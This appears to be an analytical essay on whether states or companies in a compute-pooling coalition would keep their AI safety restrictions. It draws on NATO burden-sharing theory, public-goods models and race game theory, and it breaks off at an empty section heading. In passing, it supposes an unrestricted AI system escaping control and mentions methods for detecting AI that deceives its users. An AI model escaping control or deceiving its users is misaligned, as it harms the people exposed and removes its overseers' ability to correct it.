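# Coalition Cohesion and the Pressure to Abandon AI Safety Restrictions

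## Coalitions that restrict their own AI and the ways members can defect

Some plans for surviving dangerous AI depend on a coalition of states or companies that agree to restrict their AI for safety and pool computing power to offset the resulting disadvantage. Together, the members might stay ahead of a careless competitor even if each would be too weak to do so alone. Such a plan requires enough chips, and members who keep their restrictions even when a rival is catching up, a customer wants a less restricted product, or a government urgently wants a military system. Few researchers have directly studied whether members would keep their restrictions under such pressure, and most of the evidence comes from military alliances, treaties, and how AI companies have so far handled their own promises.

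### Compute, restrictions and the safety handicap

"Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the amount of work those chips can do. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI describes compute as a critical ingredient of developing, training and deploying AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips that would have the same capacity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and says it has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022.

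A safety restriction is a limit that a developer puts on the training, use or release of its AI, giving up some capability to reduce danger. For example, removing material about pathogens from the training data can make the model worse at biology, holding back a finished model until outside testers have examined it can delay its release by months, and requiring a person's approval before the model acts can slow its work. The safety handicap is the share of capability lost to such restrictions; some writers call it the safety tax or alignment tax. A developer with a 40% handicap gets 60% of the capability that an unrestricted developer would get from the same chips.

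An outsider is a competitor that has not joined the coalition and does not restrict its AI. With equal compute, an outsider pulls ahead of a restricted developer. The restricted developer can respond by dropping its restrictions or by getting more compute, for example by pooling it with others.

Countries that train one AI model together can split a cost that none of them could pay alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can cover its own share, but training costs the same however few people use the model. The *Blueprint* projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

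There is also a safety argument for having compute to spare. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that a tighter race puts more pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety, and that a clear lead relieves it. They don't measure this effect, but it is plausible. If they are right, a lead protects the restrictions even as the restrictions reduce the lead, so a coalition with a thin lead is under the most pressure to abandon the restrictions it exists to preserve.

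### An alliance against an outsider, an agreement between rivals

Discussions of these plans often confuse alliances with arms-control agreements. In an alliance, states combine against somebody else, and each wants its partners to be strong because it may have to rely on them, whereas the parties to an arms-control agreement are each other's rivals. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), the most widely used definition of arms control comes from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who pointed out that potential enemies still share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, spending less on preparing for it, and limiting the violence if it comes. Schelling's phrase in *The Future of Arms Control* was "collaboration with potential enemies".

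The difference between an arms-control agreement and an alliance's limits on its own AI matters most when someone cheats. A state that secretly breaks an arms-control agreement grows stronger at the expense of the other party, which therefore has good reason to look for the breach and respond. An alliance member that secretly drops its AI safety restrictions also grows stronger, but its strength adds to that of its partners.

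Most writing about AI races is about the first situation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes, and rejects, the usual picture of a game between two states, each of which either races to build AI as capable as the best humans or holds back. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Only the order of the scores matters. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the other state does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The paper argues against this picture on the grounds that racing raises the risk of catastrophes that would also affect the winner, and that a state can influence whether its opponent races. Defecting in this game can only mean racing, whereas a member of a compute coalition has more ways to break its commitments.

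The proposals differ mainly in who would belong:

- **Companies.** AI developers could make the pact among themselves, though they would probably need the big cloud firms as well, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute goes to other users.
- **Democracies.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose network of partners led by the United States, with no formal international structure.
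- **Middle powers.** Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", to build advanced models jointly so as not to depend on American or Chinese ones.
- **The United States with China.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation between the rivals themselves, which is closer to arms control and would become a coalition in the full sense only if the two also pooled compute.

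None of these is a finished design for shared restrictions. The Carnegie network would include joint safety research and common rules for reporting incidents, but its members would not need to agree on every part of AI policy. They could therefore differ a good deal over how cautious to be.

### Free-riding, loosening and exit

Defection is any breach of the coalition's terms, and it takes three forms. *Free-riding* is benefiting from the coalition while contributing less than one's share. *Loosening* is relaxing one's safety restrictions, openly or secretly, while remaining a member. *Exit* is leaving the coalition and taking one's compute.

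An example with invented numbers shows how the ways a member can defect differ. Members A, B and C hold 40, 15 and 10 units of compute, and an outsider holds 30. Restrictions leave each member with 60% of the capability its compute would otherwise give, so the coalition's 65 units yield 39 units of capability, which puts it ahead of the outsider's 30. Suppose B then defects in one of several ways.

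| What B does | Coalition's capability | Outsider's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the terms | 0.6 × 65 = 39 | 30 |
| Free-rides, contributing 5 of its 15 units | 0.6 × 55 = 33 | 30 |
| Exits and stays neutral | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 30 |
| Exits, drops its restrictions and joins the outsider | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 30 + 15 = 45 |
| Stays, but drops its restrictions | 15 + 0.6 × 50 = 45 | 30 |

If B free-rides, perhaps because it would rather spend the other 10 units on its own products, the lead shrinks from 9 to 3. If B exits and stays neutral, the lead disappears. B is therefore a *pivotal member*, one whose exit would end the coalition's lead over the outsider. At 60%, the coalition needs more than 50 units of compute to stay ahead of an outsider with 30. It has 65, so losing any member with 15 or more units ends the lead. A and B are pivotal, but C, with 10 units, is not, because the coalition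 would still lead by 33 to 30 without it.

Whether a member is pivotal depends on the coalition's lead over the outsider as well as on the member's size. If the outsider grew from 30 units to 33, C's departure would also produce a tie, and every member could then threaten to leave. As a coalition's lead shrinks, more of its members gain this leverage.

Unlike an ordinary defector, which weakens its allies, a member that loosens its restrictions makes them stronger for now. In the last row of the table, B's loosening raises the coalition from 39 to 45 and its lead from 9 to 15. But B is then running 15 units of AI without safeguards, and an accident there, such as a system escaping control, could spread beyond B's border, exposing A and C to a danger they did not choose.

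A and C may well be tempted to tolerate B's defection if they discover it. Expelling B would reduce the coalition from 45 to 30, turning a comfortable lead into a tie. If B has loosened its restrictions in secret, A and C may notice only that B's models have become surprisingly good, which allies have little incentive to investigate. If A and C then loosen their own restrictions too, the coalition leads 65 to 30, its largest lead so far, but none of its members still restricts its AI.

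Tolerating B can be defended on safety grounds. With B unrestricted, A and C could let their own handicap grow from 40% to almost 70% and still lead, so B's recklessness would in effect allow them to be more cautious. Whether this is a good trade depends on where the danger comes from. If one accident anywhere can harm everyone, extra care by A and C does little about the risk that B creates. B has to weigh the gain in capability against the added chance of disaster, and the best choice for B may not be the best choice for the group.

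### Where the arithmetic misleads

Capability does not really rise in proportion to compute. Abecassis and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, which came close to the best models while spending less. In a more striking case from the Stanford report, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thanks to careful selection of training data. This is looser evidence than it first appears, because parameters measure a model's size rather than the compute behind it, and the match covered only some benchmarks. Still, an outsider with clever methods could beat a coalition with more chips.

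Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for the coalition. Suppose capability rises with the square root of compute, so that four times the chips give twice the capability. The outsider's 30 units of compute then give it a capability of about 5.5. The coalition's 65 units give it about 8.1 before the handicap and 4.8 after, so it trails even if no member defects. It would need about 83 units to match the outsider.

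That result assumes that the restrictions take 40% off the finished capability. If they instead take 40% of the chips' working time, the coalition has the equivalent of 39 unrestricted units against 30 and stays ahead, though by a smaller margin. The outcome therefore depends largely on what kind of restriction the members have adopted. More chips can make up for the computing time used by safety tests, but they are a poor substitute for knowledge that a developer has deliberately left out of a model, or for months spent waiting on an outside review.

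The figure of 45 also overstates the coalition's capability, because it counts everything B gains as a gain for the whole group, which is right only if B shares its results. A member that loosens in secret and keeps its best systems at home gives its allies less help, and it may expose them to the same accidents. After these corrections, exit still reduces the coalition's capability and loosening still increases it, but by different amounts.

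### Who holds the compute

Abecassis and colleagues, writing in November 2025, put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The first two figures come from Epoch AI data on large clusters of chips as of May 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The 75% and 72% figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show an American decline. The American share has been rising lately, reaching 78% in the first half of 2026 according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate. The report adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but that they are weaker. For Europe,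 *Compute Forecast*, by the scenario project Europe 2031, uses a share of around 5%.

These shares measure where the chips are, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that location does not determine who uses them, because customers can rent many systems from abroad. The shares also differ when counted by owner. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That exclusion could matter a lot, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71% of the world's compute. A government that leaves a coalition can seize or regulate the data centres on its soil, but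 an American firm may own the chips inside them and run the models.

With these shares in the invented example, the proposals differ greatly. In a coalition of democracies, the United States would be pivotal and probably no other member would be. Its 72% of compute would still count for 43 after the same 40% handicap, against 10 for an unrestricted China. Without the United States, all other countries except China would have about 18% between them, which would count for 11 after the handicap, and some of that compute is in Gulf monarchies that would hardly belong in a league of democracies.

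Middle powers on their own have much less AI computing power than China or the United States. The *Blueprint* counts 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These counts cover only a fraction of the world's chips, so the ratios are more informative than the totals. Abecassis and colleagues rely on cheaper methods and on future capacity, including five European "Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that construction had not begun as of June 2026.

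The United States and China together would hold more than four fifths of the total. No outsider could come near them, so they would worry about each other. If China loosened its restrictions, the United States would hardly welcome the extra capability as an ally might, and it would be much less tempted to ignore the change.

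## Free-riding on shared compute and on shared caution

When B in the earlier example kept back 10 of its 15 units of compute, it still benefited from what remained of the coalition's lead. A member can free-ride on caution in the same way, by leaving the others to do the safety research and the slow, careful testing. Economists have studied free-riding in military alliances since the 1960s. Their work applies fairly well to compute, where one member's extra chips can replace another's missing ones, but less well to caution, because extra care in one country does little to offset carelessness in another.

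### Why the largest ally pays most

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the smaller members of NATO spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, although most of them were nearer the Soviet front line and less able to defend themselves. They explained this by treating defence as a public good. A good is public if its providers cannot keep others from enjoying it, or if one more user costs them little or nothing. Once NATO had paid to defend West Germany and France, defending Belgium cost almost nothing more.

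Each member compares the cost of another unit of defence with the benefit to itself, and ignores the benefit to its allies. Defence provided by allies is like extra income, and a country usually spends only part of any extra income on defence, so the more its allies spend, the less it spends itself. Its best response is the amount it would choose at each level of allied spending. The alliance settles where every member's spending is a best response to everyone else's.

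Suppose two allies, A and B, can buy military strength at a cost of 1 per unit, and their combined strength is G. A values this strength at 40 ln G and B at 15 ln G, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The next unit is worth 40/G to A and 15/G to B. A keeps buying until 40/G falls to 1, at 40 units. B on its own would stop at 15. But once A has 40 units, the next one is worth only 0.38 to B, so B buys none. Even if B started with 15 units and A added 25, B would stop replacing its worn-out equipment and A would replace it instead, until A was paying for everything.

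B gets 15/55 of the benefit, or 27%, and pays nothing. The total is also too small. The next unit is worth 55/G to the two allies together, so they would do best to buy 55 units. The missing 15 units would cost 15 and bring benefits of 12.7 to A and 4.8 to B, but neither ally gains enough to buy them alone.

The all-or-nothing result comes from the simple formula. In a more realistic version, B contributes something, but less than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are alike except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and income. If Big Atlantis also buys twice as much defence, the burden is proportional, but this cannot last. One more unit of defence costs the same in both countries but protects twice as many people in Big Atlantis, so either Big Atlantis will want more or Little Atlantis will want less.

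A could try to escape this by committing to buy nothing. B would then buy 15 units, and A would be slightly better off than if it had bought 40 (108.3 against 107.6 after costs), but the alliance would have less than half its former strength. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that this can happen whenever the keener party moves first and the two parties' interests are similar enough. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that the United States could make such a threat credible, since if it really disarmed, it might lose its independence before its allies could respond. A threat to expel a small ally isn't very credible either, because the ally might fall to the enemy and make the enemy stronger.

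For the same reason, they saw little use in lecturing allies about fairness, and recommended splitting the cost of each additional unit in proportion to the benefit each ally gets from it. If A paid 40/55 of the cost of every unit and B paid 15/55, both would want exactly 55 units. B probably wouldn't agree to pay for the 40 units it now gets free, but it might share the cost of the other 15. For those 15, A would pay 10.9 for a benefit of 12.7, and B would pay 4.1 for a benefit of 4.8.

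### Sixty years of NATO accounts

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 1964 data for 14 NATO members. The United States, with the largest economy, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, with the smallest, spent 1.7%. They ranked the members by national product and by the share of it spent on defence, then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The result, 0.49, is statistically significant but sensitive to individual countries. It falls to 0.36 if only the United States is dropped and rises to 0.73 if only Portugal is. Portugal was among the poorest members but spent 7.7%, partly to suppress the independence movement in Angola.

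A second test fits the theory better. NATO members also shared depots and pipelines, and each paid a negotiated percentage of every cost. Here the pattern reversed, and members with higher incomes tended to spend a smaller share of their income on these facilities (a correlation of −0.54). Relative to income, Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States. The cost-sharing rule may not fully explain the reversal, since the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries. Still, a compute coalition could copy the rule by having each member pay a fixed percentage of the cost of every new data centre.

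Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* reviews five later studies, together covering 1950 to 1999. In those studies, the main result, the link between size and burden, weakened after 1961 and had largely disappeared by the late 1960s. In the paper's own data, for 1999 to 2010, the link reappears only in the final year. With a broader measure that adds peacekeeping and foreign aid, it returns from 2004.

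Sandler and others explain the change with the joint-product model, in which the same spending yields both a public good and private benefits for the country that pays. In the 1950s NATO relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which protected every member no matter who paid for the missiles. In 1967 it adopted a doctrine of "flexible response", which relied more on conventional forces. Soldiers on a border protect their own country more than a distant ally, so a member that cut its army now lost protection that its allies would not replace.

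If this is right, each member's share of the spending should roughly match its share of the benefits. Researchers estimated the benefits by averaging a member's shares of NATO's total income, population and exposed borders. The shares matched in most of the years they tested between 1965 and 1999, but not after 2002, when NATO was fighting in Afghanistan and taking in new members. This is rather weak support, because the three measures are weighted equally only because nobody knows the right weights, and a test with so few countries can easily miss a mismatch.

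Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, point out that big countries have wider interests to defend, so they would spend more even if nobody were free-riding. Using a method that avoids this problem, they found that smaller allies do free-ride, but that the smallest do so no more than the somewhat larger ones, which does not support a neat relation between size and burden. In the laboratory experiments of *Brothers in Arms* (2010), allied players free-rode far less than theory predicts, even when they had no contact with one another, but this solidarity could quickly vanish once the outside enemy was gone.

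In *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, Lanoszka questions what should count as a contribution. He argues that European allies may look like free-riders because they agreed during the Cold War to go without nuclear weapons in return for American protection. A compute coalition would face the same problem. A member that contributes few chips but gives up a profitable, dangerous system has made a contribution that a count of chips would miss.

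The joint-product model is encouraging for compute, because a government has reasons to pay for data centres that serve its own companies and researchers, whatever its allies do. But it is tempted to use the chips at home, much as Portugal used its army in Angola while that army counted towards NATO's strength. Private benefits may therefore increase the number of chips that members own without increasing the share they pool. Caution has fewer private benefits. It protects a country's own people from accidents, but it reduces the country's capability, and much of the benefit goes to people in other countries.

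### What Russia and Washington changed

Olson and Zeckhauser made an exception for all-out war or extreme insecurity, when a country might not cut its own effort as its allies do more. Britain maintained its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while the United States was mobilising.

NATO's recent history shows something similar in peacetime. Its defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2% of GDP on defence, and its leaders renewed the pledge in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. The Washington think tank CSIS (2026), in *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, counts only three members at that level in 2014 and seven in 2022. Spending by Canada and the European members grew by 33% after inflation over those eight years, or about 4% a year. It grew by another 54% in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, or more than 15%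 a year. According to NATO (2026), these members' spending rose from 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025.

The increase is largest near Russia. *Defence Spending*, by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026), reports 2026 estimates of 5.33% of GDP for Lithuania, 5.11% for Estonia, 4.92% for Latvia and 4.68% for Poland. The American share fell from 3.71% in 2014 to about 3.2% (The National, *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence*, 2026). In 1964 the biggest ally spent the largest share of its income, and now three of the smallest do. The joint-product model can explain this because Estonian troops protect Estonia first, while the simple theory cannot, since Estonia's budget hardly affects NATO's total strength.

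American pressure seems to have worked differently. The United States has pressed the whole alliance, so pressure alone does not explain why Lithuania spends more than three times as large a share of GDP as Slovenia. It may explain why so many members stopped just above the 2% target, because wanting to satisfy an ally, unlike fear, gives a country a reason to stop there. The German broadcaster DW listed ten members that reported between 2.00% and 2.05% for 2025. ICDS, using revised figures based on actual spending, put three of them (Albania, Czechia and Slovenia) below 2%.

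The two influences are hard to separate after 2022. At their 2025 summit, NATO members promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, including 3.5% on core defence. ICDS describes the larger budgets as a response to both Russia and American demands. In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to make American "dues" depend on what the other members spend. If he meant NATO's common funds, the sum at stake is small. The American share is about 14.9% of €4.6 billion, or roughly €0.7 billion, compared with a national defence budget of more than $800 billion. He also announced a review of American forces in Europe, which is a greater worry for allies. The review resembles A's threat to buy less and leave the rest to B, and that threat is more believable now than it was in 1966.

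The United States still pays more than its share. In 1964 it had 60% of the members' combined income and did 71% of the spending. In 2025 it had 52% of the income and did 60% of the spending, according to Airforce Technology (2026). Some of that money pays for American commitments in other parts of the world, so the gap overstates how much the allies free-ride.

This record suggests that a dangerous outsider would do more than a formal quota to make members of a compute coalition contribute chips. A quota would probably still raise the lowest contributions, though many members would contribute only the minimum and a few would report more than they delivered.

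### Adding up, best shot and weakest link

So far the total has been a simple sum, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that for some public goods it can depend on the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good). Varian illustrates all three cases with a city's defences. Their strength depends on the builders' combined effort if there is one solid wall, on the lowest point if the wall varies in height, and on the highest wall if there are several, one behind another.

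Pooled compute is roughly the sum of what members contribute. If one member contributes ten units less, another can make up the difference, so members have an incentive to free-ride in the way Olson and Zeckhauser described.

A published safety discovery is closer to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its users, everybody can adopt it, and a second, inferior method adds little. Each member would therefore rather let another do the research. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn under each of the three rules. They found the most free-riding with best-shot goods and the least with weakest-link goods.

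In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. A developer pays the full cost of making its systems safe, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the world, so developers acting alone will probably do too little. They add that a powerful state may have enough at stake to pay for some safety work whatever others do. That could be enough for research, since the world needs only one good answer. But some safety methods also make AI more capable, or need capable AI to work, so their owner may not want to publish them. Every developer must also apply any discovery to its own systems, giving up some capability to do so.

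Accident prevention is closer to a weakest-link problem, in which the group's safety depends most on its least careful member. Suppose five members each have an independent 2% chance per year of a serious failure that would harm them all. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one failure is 9.6%. If one member loosens its restrictions and its own chance of failure rises to 20%, the chance of at least one failure in the group rises to 26%.

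| Each member's yearly chance of a serious failure | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Five members at 2% | 9.6% |
| Four at 2%, one at 20% | 26.2% |
| Four at 1%, one at 20% | 23.2% |
| Four at 0%, one at 20% | 20.0% |
| Ten members at 2% | 18.3% |

The four careful members can do little about this. Halving their own risk lowers the total by only three percentage points, and eliminating it still leaves 20%. In the last row, five more members bring more chips, but if each runs its own advanced AI, they nearly double the chance of an accident. These figures assume that members fail independently. Members that all rely on the same flawed safety method would tend to fail together, which makes a year without any failure more likely but years with failures much worse.

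The careful members' efforts still reduce the total risk in this example, so it is not a strict weakest-link case. When each member's risk is low, the combined risk is close to the sum of the individual risks (five risks of 2% sum to 10%, and the true figure is 9.6%). A member that makes its AI safer therefore does all the work and gets perhaps a fifth of the benefit, which again encourages ordinary free-riding. Unlike with compute, the other members cannot make up for one that does too little, because they have so little risk of their own left to remove.

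Theft fits the strict version better. If all five members hold a copy of the same dangerous model, a thief can target the least protected copy, and extra security on the others doesn't help. Each member therefore wants to match the lowest security spending among the others, up to the level it would choose for itself. If it spent less, its own copy would become the easiest target. Varian shows that the members could settle at any common level from zero up to a maximum. All of them would prefer the maximum, and each will keep to it if it trusts the others to do so. This coordination problem is easier to solve than free-riding. In Varian's model, the members reach the best of these outcomes if they act in turn and can see what the others have done.

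That best outcome may still be poor. The maximum is the level preferred by the member with the least to gain from security relative to what it gives up, and a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member. Secrecy adds to the problem. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that when members know only their own costs, even the best outcome they can reach is inefficient. AI developers would often be in this position, because outsiders can hardly tell how much capability a developer has lost to a restriction.

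Coordination helps less with goods that fall between the sum and the strict minimum of members' contributions, such as protection against independent accidents. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) finds that these "weaker-link" goods have a single stable outcome, so members cannot reach a better one just by trusting each other more. They have to change what each of them gains from being careful. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that members can do this by designing institutions that leave everyone better off and that nobody has a reason to abandon. This leaves open how large such a self-enforcing group can be.

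### Whether a coalition can shut out its shirkers

Free-riding depends largely on what the coalition can withhold. Blomquist and colleagues sort goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep others out. By these tests a chip is a private good, since two members cannot use its full capacity at once and whoever controls it can refuse access. A finished model is closer to a club good, because many members can use copies of it but its owner decides who gets one. The coalition's lead over the outsider and the absence of accidents are public goods, so a member that shirks still benefits from them.

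In the example of the allies with 40 and 15, B gets benefits worth 55.3 at no cost by free-riding. If A could shut B out completely, B would buy 15 units for itself and be left with 25.6 after paying for them. If B instead paid for 15 of a shared 55, it would be left with 45.1. B would therefore pay if A could make the threat of exclusion believable, and A would gain as well. This calculation assumes that A can withhold everything B values, but B can refuse to pay and still keep whatever public benefits it cares about.

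A compute coalition can thus punish a shirker in a way that NATO mostly cannot, by refusing it computing time or the newest model without expelling it. This also restrains some careless members, because a member that depends on the shared compute cannot run dangerous experiments without it. The threat is much weaker against a member with large data centres on its own soil, which can keep running its own chips. If that member is pivotal, a dispute over access might drive it out and make the others lose their lead.

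## When loosening restrictions becomes the better choice for a member

A member that loosens its restrictions gains capability but accepts a greater risk of disaster. This trade becomes more attractive as the reward for being ahead grows, as the member worries less about accidents, and as its prospects under restriction get worse. Game theorists have modelled similar choices, but mostly for rivals racing each other. A compute coalition also faces an outsider that never agreed to any limits, which affects who defects and why.

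### Defecting in order to win

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine two rival powers that have agreed to limit their AI. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once either side discovers a breach, the agreement collapses and both race without limits. The choice depends on three quantities:

- U(W) is the value to a state of winning the race without a catastrophe. Continued cooperation is worth 1, so a U(W) of 1.5 means that the state values dominance half as much again as the status quo.
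- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race, given that it defected first.

Losing counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. The expected value of defecting is therefore the three terms multiplied together, and a state keeps the agreement as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

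If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10%, the first two terms multiply to 1.35, so a state gains by defecting only if it expects a better than 74% chance of winning. If U(W) is 2, the threshold drops to 56%. Two evenly matched rivals would each have a 50% chance in an open race, so even a small head start would then make defecting the better choice. Quick detection keeps the head start small, and rewards can make cooperation worth more than 1. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a bargain, in which the leader shares discoveries with a laggard that holds back.

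These values are little more than educated guesses. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of state. U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 for a state that is content with what it has. For the 10%, they started from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the average future, and because they also count lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war.

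If P(doom) is high enough, even a state certain to win by defecting, with a P(W|D) of 1, does better to keep the agreement. This holds when U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, or equivalently when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W). (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2.) The threshold is 33% for a U(W) of 1.5, 50% for 2 and 75% for 4. But as Aarne and Petrie point out, a state sure of winning could slow down and use some of its lead to improve safety, which would lower P(doom) until defecting was the better choice again.

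The same calculation applies to joining. A leader with an 80% chance of winning an open race would turn down the agreement at the values above, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than 17%.

In this model, states defect only out of ambition. If a state values dominance no more than its present position, U(W) is 1, and the product can't exceed 1 whatever the odds. This assumption fits two rivals whose agreement covers everyone who matters, because a state that keeps the agreement is safe. It doesn't fit a compute coalition, whose members could keep their promises and still lose to the outsider.

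### Defecting out of fear

The model needs one change to include an outsider: staying restricted no longer guarantees a value of 1. The version below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a member gets 1 if it ends up on the winning side, whether alone or with its allies, and 0 if the outsider wins or a catastrophe happens. The member then has no wish to dominate anyone. It stays restricted if

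chance of being on the winning side while restricted > (1 − added catastrophe risk) × chance after loosening.

The added catastrophe risk is the chance that loosening itself causes a disaster. The member faces other risks whatever it does, such as an accident in the outsider's laboratories, but these reduce the value of loosening and of keeping the restrictions equally, so they don't affect which is better.

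| Situation | Stay restricted | Loosen, adding a 10% risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition is well ahead | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | Stay restricted |
| The outsider catches up | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 | Loosen |
| The coalition is far behind | 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099 | Stay restricted |

The member's values and its estimate of the danger are the same in the first two rows. Only the outsider's position changes, but the member goes from keeping its restrictions to accepting a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The member would tolerate an added risk of about 5% at most when the coalition is well ahead, and up to 25% when the outsider has caught up. In the last row, the race is almost lost and loosening would hardly help, so the member is less tempted again. It would still be tempted if loosening offered a real chance of a comeback.

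*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two heads of AI companies who described this kind of fear in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, though they fit fear better than ambition.

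The two motives can also combine. If loosening made victory worth 10% more to the member, perhaps because it would then lead the alliance, the product in the first row would become 0.9 × 0.95 × 1.1, or about 0.94. That is more than 0.90, so a slightly ambitious member would loosen even when the coalition was comfortably ahead.

A member that loosens its restrictions purely out of fear might not have to hide it. If all the members would share the victory and suffer the catastrophe equally, loosening that raises one member's prospects from 0.60 to 0.72 does the same for the others, who might well vote for it. Members come into conflict when one of them keeps the gains, when they disagree about the danger, or when the first to loosen causes others to follow.

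### How one member's loosening spreads

Suppose the outsider has caught up and B loosens its restrictions. If B shares what it gains, the coalition's chance of winning rises from 0.60 to 0.80. C now has less reason to loosen, because B has already taken the risk and improved the odds for both of them. A cascade begins only if something cancels this benefit.

| After B loosens | C stays restricted | C loosens too | C's better choice |
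|---|---|---|---|
| B shares its gains | 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79 | Stay restricted |
| B shares its gains, but the outsider speeds up in response | 0.65 | 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74 | Loosen |
| B keeps its gains to itself | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 | Loosen |

In the middle row, the outsider reacts by buying more chips. C loosens, and the outsider speeds up again. A now gets 0.68 by staying restricted or 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.72, by loosening, so it loosens as well. Each member made the better choice at the time. But each of the three has added a 10% risk, so the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from their own AI is 0.9³, or 73%. Multiplied by a 0.80 chance of winning, this gives 0.58, slightly worse than the 0.60 they had when everyone was restricted.

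A far-sighted B would foresee the cascade and keep its restrictions, unless it expected A or C to loosen theirs first. In that case, keeping them would gain B little, and the expectation alone could cause the cascade. A pivotal member leaving the coalition can also start a cascade, because it puts the remaining members in the same position as if the outsider had caught up.

There is some experimental evidence that people follow each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

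The results did not support either of the researchers' predictions, that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would choose safety more often. The researchers then searched the data from 338 participants for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round. Players who were ahead also seemed to take fewer risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

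These findings came from an unplanned analysis, so they need to be replicated. The players were also opponents rather than allies, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. But if people copy a rival's recklessness even when the rival alone would suffer for it, a coalition can't count on its members to keep their restrictions when one of them abandons its own.

### What race models add about numbers, closeness and secrecy

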